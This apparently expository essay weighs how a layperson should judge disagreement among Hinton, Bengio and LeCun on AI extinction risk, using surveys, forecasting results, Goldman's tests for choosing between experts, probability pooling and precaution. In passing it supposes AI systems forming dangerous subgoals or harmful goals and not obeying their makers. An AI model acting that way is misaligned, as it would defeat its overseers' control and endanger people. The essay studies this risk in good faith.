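Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to look for a reason for the disagreement. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many did not know basic ideas from the safety literature. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's worry about subgoals. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

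One explanation is that some researchers are calm because they have never encountered the arguments. If so, their opinion should count for less, just as a doctor's opinion of a drug counts for less if the doctor has not read the trials. The other explanation is self-selection, in which people who already find the danger plausible go on to read about it and people who find it silly do not. In that case, it would be rash to conclude that reading more would change the skeptics' minds.

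Field's single survey shows that familiarity and concern go together, but not why. AI Impacts found a weaker version of the same pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had not, which suggests that reading and reflection have at most a modest effect on people's views.

Field's sample is also small. About 10% of the people he contacted took part, and few of them worked on AI safety, so the link between knowledge and concern may depend heavily on a handful of specialists. Unfamiliarity with the arguments also doesn't explain the laureates' split, since LeCun has publicly debated Bengio on AI risk.

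### Do experts forecast well?

Even a perfect survey would show only what researchers believe, not how well they predict. The main evidence on that comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

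The experts on the 2026 panel put the chance of the same kind of catastrophe at 10% even if progress is rapid, so expert estimates have not obviously risen since 2022, despite AI's new capabilities. However, the panel and the tournament surveyed different experts, and the tournament did not ask its experts to assume a speed of progress.

Superforecasters take the risks of AI in general seriously. In the 2026 panel, they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least one event by 2050 that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a similar figure, 62%, but the two groups disagree about extreme outcomes.

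In September 2025 the institute published the scores for the tournament's short-run questions. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both expected much slower progress in AI than happened, and the superforecasters were further off. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

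*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same order over the following period. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated 18 months of progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey also underestimated progress. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but it took about three. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

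Technical experts have forecast AI progress badly, but less badly than superforecasters have. This is some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk. The probability of an AI catastrophe is roughly the probability that very capable AI arrives multiplied by the probability that it then goes disastrously wrong, and the superforecasters seem to have been too low on the first. The experts on the 2026 panel put the risk five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the same ratio applied to the superforecasters in the tournament, their estimate would rise from 0.38% to about 2%, not far below the experts' 3%. This is only an illustration, because the ratio comes from different people answering a different question.

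Hinton and LeCun disagree most about the other half of the calculation, whether capable AI would go disastrously wrong, and short-run forecasting scores are little help in judging that. Someone could predict olympiad medals perfectly and still have no idea whether a superhuman system would obey its makers. In the tournament, the best forecasters on short-run questions were not noticeably more or less worried about long-run risks than the worst. Forecasts of very small probabilities are also fragile. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the tournament's organizers in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower if they were shown the odds of some other unlikely events beforehand.

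Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose one person gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, as Hinton did in September 2026, and another gives it no chance at all. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the first person will have assigned a 90% probability to what happened and the second 100%, which favors the second by only ten to nine. Smaller disasters will be more informative, because forecasters can be right or wrong about them more than once. Both groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that if AI does cause an event of the 50-death or $100 billion kind by 2050, there is an even chance that it will come by 2035. The response of governments and companies would also test LeCun's belief that engineers learn from failures in time.

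## What a non-expert can infer when experts disagree

Philosophers disagree about how a layperson should defer even to a single expert. Some think the expert's verdict should replace her own reasons, and others think she should weigh it along with them (Lange 2025, *Epistemic Deference to AI*). Neither view helps her decide which of three laureates to believe. Lange proposes that people withhold or reconsider deference to an AI system when a comparably reliable authority disagrees with it. So she needs some reason to think one laureate more reliable on this question before deferring to him over another.

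### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices can rarely check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other does not. Bengio does well by this test. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he replies to thirteen positions he disagrees with, including the claims that human-level AI is impossible and that treaties will not work. LeCun has debated him many times and has given his own reasons, though calling a takeover "science fiction" doesn't answer any objection. But Bengio chose and worded the objections himself, so his list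 shows that he knows the opposing case but doesn't show that his opponents have no reply.

Some of the argument is too hard for a non-expert to judge. Hinton said that his dispute with LeCun is all about whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying, according to an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023). Hinton thinks it does. LeCun thinks that understanding the world requires acting on it physically. Hinton replied that this is tough on astrophysicists, who can't act on black holes. A non-expert can see that the reply is clever but will find it harder to tell whether it is right, since astrophysicists have plenty of experience acting on other things.

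Outside recognition does little to help a non-expert choose among the three, because their prizes rewarded research rather than foresight. Bengio does have one credential that concerns risk directly. When he wrote his 2024 replies, he was chairing an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which brought together more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. He probably knows the evidence and the range of opinion better than the other two, though that doesn't guarantee that his conclusions are right.

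To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun has the most obvious financial interest, as the head of an AI company. But Bengio's nonprofit attracts support from people who think present AI is unsafe, although he was worried before he founded it. Hinton would also find it embarrassing to retract three years of warnings. On balance, these interests are a reason to give LeCun's opinion somewhat less weight, but not to think that he is wrong.

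Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence of all. Only astronomers can predict an eclipse, but anyone can check on the day whether they were right. The laureates' great success was to stick with neural networks when most researchers preferred symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. All three share that success, and their later predictions have been worse:

- Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. He now admits that he underestimated the time by a factor of about three, according to dig.watch.
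- Bengio wrote that before ChatGPT he had expected its abilities to be decades away.
- LeCun's 2023 forecast that language models would be a passing fad has not come true so far.

Hinton's mistake is a reason to be wary of his short timelines, and LeCun's of his low opinion of current systems. Neither mistake is much evidence about extinction. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction afterwards, as they could a forecast of an eclipse.

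*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that assessing experts in this way can reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgement. That seems too pessimistic in general, since a novice can learn to avoid a doctor whose patients keep dying. But it is nearly right for the laureates, because Bengio comes out only slightly ahead and LeCun only slightly behind, which is not enough to settle anything.

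### Do two alarms outweigh one dismissal?

The remaining test is agreement from other experts, and the claim that two alarmed laureates out of three are evidence of a serious risk relies on it. To see when that claim holds, suppose, using invented numbers, that a non-expert starts out 10% confident that the risk is serious. She thinks an expert would be 70% likely to be alarmed if the risk is serious and 40% likely if it is not.

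One alarm then multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and one dismissal multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. She starts with odds of 1 to 9, or 10% confidence. Two alarms and a dismissal multiply her odds by 1.75 × 1.75 × 0.5 ≈ 1.53, which raises her confidence to 14.5%. This assumes that the three experts made up their minds independently. If the second alarm merely repeats the first, it adds no evidence, so the multiplier is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875 and her confidence falls to 8.9%.

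Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Counting the followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. For Bengio's alarm to add to Hinton's, the following has to hold:

P(Bengio alarmed | Hinton alarmed, risk serious) > P(Bengio alarmed | Hinton alarmed, risk not serious)

For Bengio's agreement with Hinton to count as additional evidence, Bengio must be more likely to agree when Hinton is right than when Hinton is wrong. He could meet this condition without having reached his view in complete isolation, for example by hearing Hinton's reasons, looking for flaws in them and finding none.

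The evidence suggests that Hinton's and Bengio's worries about AI are only partly independent. Hinton explained his change of mind in 2023 by the advantages that digital intelligence may have over biological intelligence (University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*), while Bengio's first long post on the subject that year was about how autonomous systems could acquire harmful goals. However, in his 2024 replies Bengio endorsed Hinton's argument about digital computation and mentioned that the three most cited experts in AI were now worried. Those three are Bengio himself, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, who worked with Hinton on AlexNet, the 2012 system that started the deep learning boom. Hinton and Bengio were also both reacting to the release of ChatGPT, and both rely on the idea that AI systems will form dangerous subgoals, which was in the safety literature long before either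 of them spoke up.

Some philosophers think Goldman is too strict about dependence. David Coady argues that an expert's decision to trust a colleague is itself evidence, because experts are better than laypeople at telling who deserves trust. Jennifer Lackey argues that agreement still counts when people got an opinion from someone else but stay alert to reasons against it, rather than merely repeating it. Bengio seems to have stayed alert in this way. In 2023 he said he had been asking people for weeks to convince him that he shouldn't worry, and that nobody had (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*).

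His alarm therefore probably adds some evidence to Hinton's, but less than a fully independent alarm would. In the example, if there is a 50% chance that the second expert copied the first and a 50% chance that he judged independently, the non-expert ends up at 10.6%, almost where she started. Her confidence drops below 10% if the chance of copying is more than about 63%.

LeCun also worked with both of the others, as a postdoc in Hinton's research group and later with Bengio at Bell Labs. Since he disagrees with both about AI risk, he did not copy his view from them, but he may have picked it up from the many other researchers who held it.

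The result depends even more on how readily experts become alarmed. The table keeps the 10% starting point and assumes full independence:

| Chance of alarm if the risk is serious | Chance of alarm if it is not | Confidence after two alarms and one dismissal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 40% | 14.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 5.9% |
| 40% | 10% | 54% |

If experts are easily alarmed, LeCun's calm is surprising and outweighs the warnings from Hinton and Bengio. If experts are hard to alarm, those two warnings are very strong evidence of danger. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how worried experts would be if AI were safe. So the fact that two of the three laureates are worried has no fixed strength as evidence, and it could even be evidence against the risk.

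### Averaging the estimates

Averaging the laureates' estimates looks like a neutral way to avoid choosing between them. Suppose Hinton says 15% (the middle of his public range), Bengio says 20%, and LeCun says 0.01% (a number made up for this example). The arithmetic mean is 11.7%.

Another common method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the cube root of the product of the three odds, and converts the result back to a probability. Here the odds are about 0.176, 0.25 and 0.0001, and the cube root of their product is about 0.0164, which gives a probability of 1.6%. The same three opinions therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of seven, depending on the method.

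The gap arises because making the smallest number even smaller barely changes the ordinary mean. If LeCun said one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the ordinary mean would still be 11.7%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.35%. If he said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the other two thought. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the ordinary mean is misleading when uncertainty about AI risk spans several orders of magnitude. In a forum discussion of the essay, Bates defended the geometric mean of odds as a default but accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for the ordinary mean.

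The choice between the ordinary mean and the geometric mean depends on what one thinks the estimates represent. If one laureate is right and the non-expert cannot tell which, the ordinary mean is correct, because each estimate has a one-in-three chance of being the true one. If all three are rough estimates of the same quantity, with errors of up to a factor of a hundred, the geometric mean makes more sense. The laureates appear to hold different theories of how AI will behave, which favors the ordinary mean, but weighting them equally is still a choice. Bengio's 20% also covers catastrophes short of extinction, which complicates either average.

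### Hinton's two estimates

Hinton has given two estimates, which causes a further problem. In a 2024 video, he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. He added that he did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and that 10–20% was plausible once he considered the opinions of everybody he knew. *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, a list of references for a video, traces the remark to a clip posted on X.

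People often quote only half of this remark. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, prints the 50% sentence on its page of expert opinions without the explanation that followed. The remark is also easy to confuse with another from the same year, reported in BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), which is about AI outsmarting humanity, not wiping it out.

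Hinton lowered his public figure to account for people who disagree with him, presumably including LeCun, so averaging it with LeCun's estimate counts LeCun's view twice. Using 50% instead of 15% raises the ordinary mean in the example from 11.7% to 23.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.8%.

Somebody who wants to defer to Hinton alone should use his public figure, because he has already adjusted it for his colleagues' opinions, and he knows them and their reasons better than an outsider does. But anyone pooling the laureates' opinions should use his private figure, which leaves out that adjustment. Bengio's 20% may also reflect other experts' opinions. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he recommended averaging probabilities from, for example, a poll of experts, although it is unclear whether he got his own number that way.

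### Is building AI the right expertise?

All of this assumes that the laureates' opinions on extinction deserve some weight. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 forum post, discusses how much, and was written after a friend of the author changed his mind because of Hinton's warnings. The post credits the three as deep learning experts whose unpopular bet on neural networks paid off. But it argues that they made the bet partly for the wrong reason, the resemblance to the brain, and that they did not foresee the recent acceleration. It concludes that there are "no real experts" on where AI is heading, at least not like the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do. The laureates deserve more weight than most other sources, but the friend should not have changed his mind so much because of Hinton alone.

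The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne says experts commit "epistemic trespassing" when they pass judgement on a question in a field where they lack competence. He notes that many questions belong to several fields at once, so an expert in one of them can trespass without noticing. Whether AI will kill everyone is such a question, since the answer depends on politics, economics and military affairs as well as computer science. Bengio agrees, writing that his proposed poll would require "background in multiple areas of expertise, not just in AI".

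Both camps can object that the other side's experts have the wrong expertise. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, made this "wrong experts" objection to skeptics. He argued that knowing how to develop AI does not make someone an expert on AI safety, just as an authority on cement is not necessarily an authority on where to put emergency exits. Two years later, the same argument applied to Hinton's warnings about AI risk, since he had spent his career developing AI. Counting only safety researchers does not solve the problem, because they are largely self-selected.

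The objection therefore gives a non-expert reason to discount both alarm and dismissal. If she ignores the laureates, she goes back to what she thought before she heard from them, and LeCun's confidence can no longer reassure her. In the worked example, if experts were alarmed 55% of the time when the risk was serious and 50% of the time when it was not, two alarms and a dismissal would raise her estimate of the chance that the risk is serious from 10% to only 10.8%.

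Experts still deserve some deference, because parts of the question are technical. An AI researcher knows more than a diplomat about how capable AI will become, whether training gives it goals that nobody chose, and whether its makers could detect this, but not about how governments would respond. Some of the relevant knowledge is also confined to the companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Bengio said that laboratory scientists typically notice risks months before a model's public release, and that society needs to hear from them, as 董 reported. This early access is a good reason to listen to staff about how unreleased models behave, but a weaker reason to accept their estimates of extinction risk, which depend on much else. It also counts slightly against deferring to the laureates, none of whom now works at a leading laboratory.

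Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI, no matter who makes them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to extrapolate from similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on personal judgement, and they call the result "feelings dressed up as numbers".

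A non-expert could not settle the disagreement by checking the experts' track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But to be 95% sure that the first would score better, one would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

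This is a strong argument against treating 10% or 20% as a measurement, and Hinton would probably agree, since he has called such numbers gut feelings. But it does not show that the true risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why estimates may be too high, such as that people go into AI research because they believe it can change the world. They leave out reasons why estimates may be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. They also say that, if anything, trained forecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, but this looks doubtful now that superforecasters have done worse at predicting AI progress. Bengio's middle position seems about right. He compares expert probabilities to economists' long-term predictions, which are not enough to drive policy alone but still carry information.

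### From disagreement to precaution

A non-expert may never work out which laureate is right, but governments still have to act. Bengio told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that AI researchers disagree about which future is coming and that "nobody has a crystal ball". He concluded that public policy should fund research that reduces the uncertainty and should avoid the catastrophic cases. In his 2024 replies he added that, with stakes this high, people need very strong evidence before deciding there is nothing to worry about.

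Huw Price defends the same asymmetry in *Big bang, low bar*. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price accepts that major figures are on both sides of the AI debate, but argues that those who want to set the risk aside have far more to prove. He uses commercial aviation as a crude benchmark, with about one serious accident per ten million flights, and regards that rate as an upper bound on the acceptable risk to humanity. Even the 0.01% assumed for LeCun above is a thousand times higher.

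A non-expert can reach a similar conclusion without Price's benchmark. Suppose she is 90% sure that LeCun is right that the risk is 0.01%, and puts the remaining 10% on Bengio's estimate of 20%. Her overall estimate is then about 2%, nearly all of it from the chance that LeCun is wrong. She could ignore the danger only if she were almost certain that LeCun is right, which is hard to justify when two equally decorated colleagues disagree with him. But the disagreement supports precaution only by ruling out confident dismissal. If LeCun changed his mind, there would be less disagreement and a stronger case for precaution.

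The main objection is that precaution has drawbacks. Slower progress could delay medical treatments, and Bengio accepts that a cure for cancer might come "a bit later". Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restrictions on openly released models would burden people and companies who benefit from those models. They argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also expect restrictions on AI development to make an existential catastrophe more likely. A reader replied that this claim is oddly confident for an essay about how little anyone can know. That criticism is fair, but the argument about freedom does not depend on the claim.

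Price thus puts the burden of proof on the opposite side from Narayanan and Kapoor. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because some precautions require much more sacrifice than others. An estimate of 2%, however shaky, is more than enough to justify safety research, outside testing and better monitoring of AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favor policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. Halting AI development would require much more sacrifice, and the case for it depends on how large the risk is, whether a halt would reduce it, and whether other countries would join in. A non-expert can learn very little about any of these from the laureates' split.
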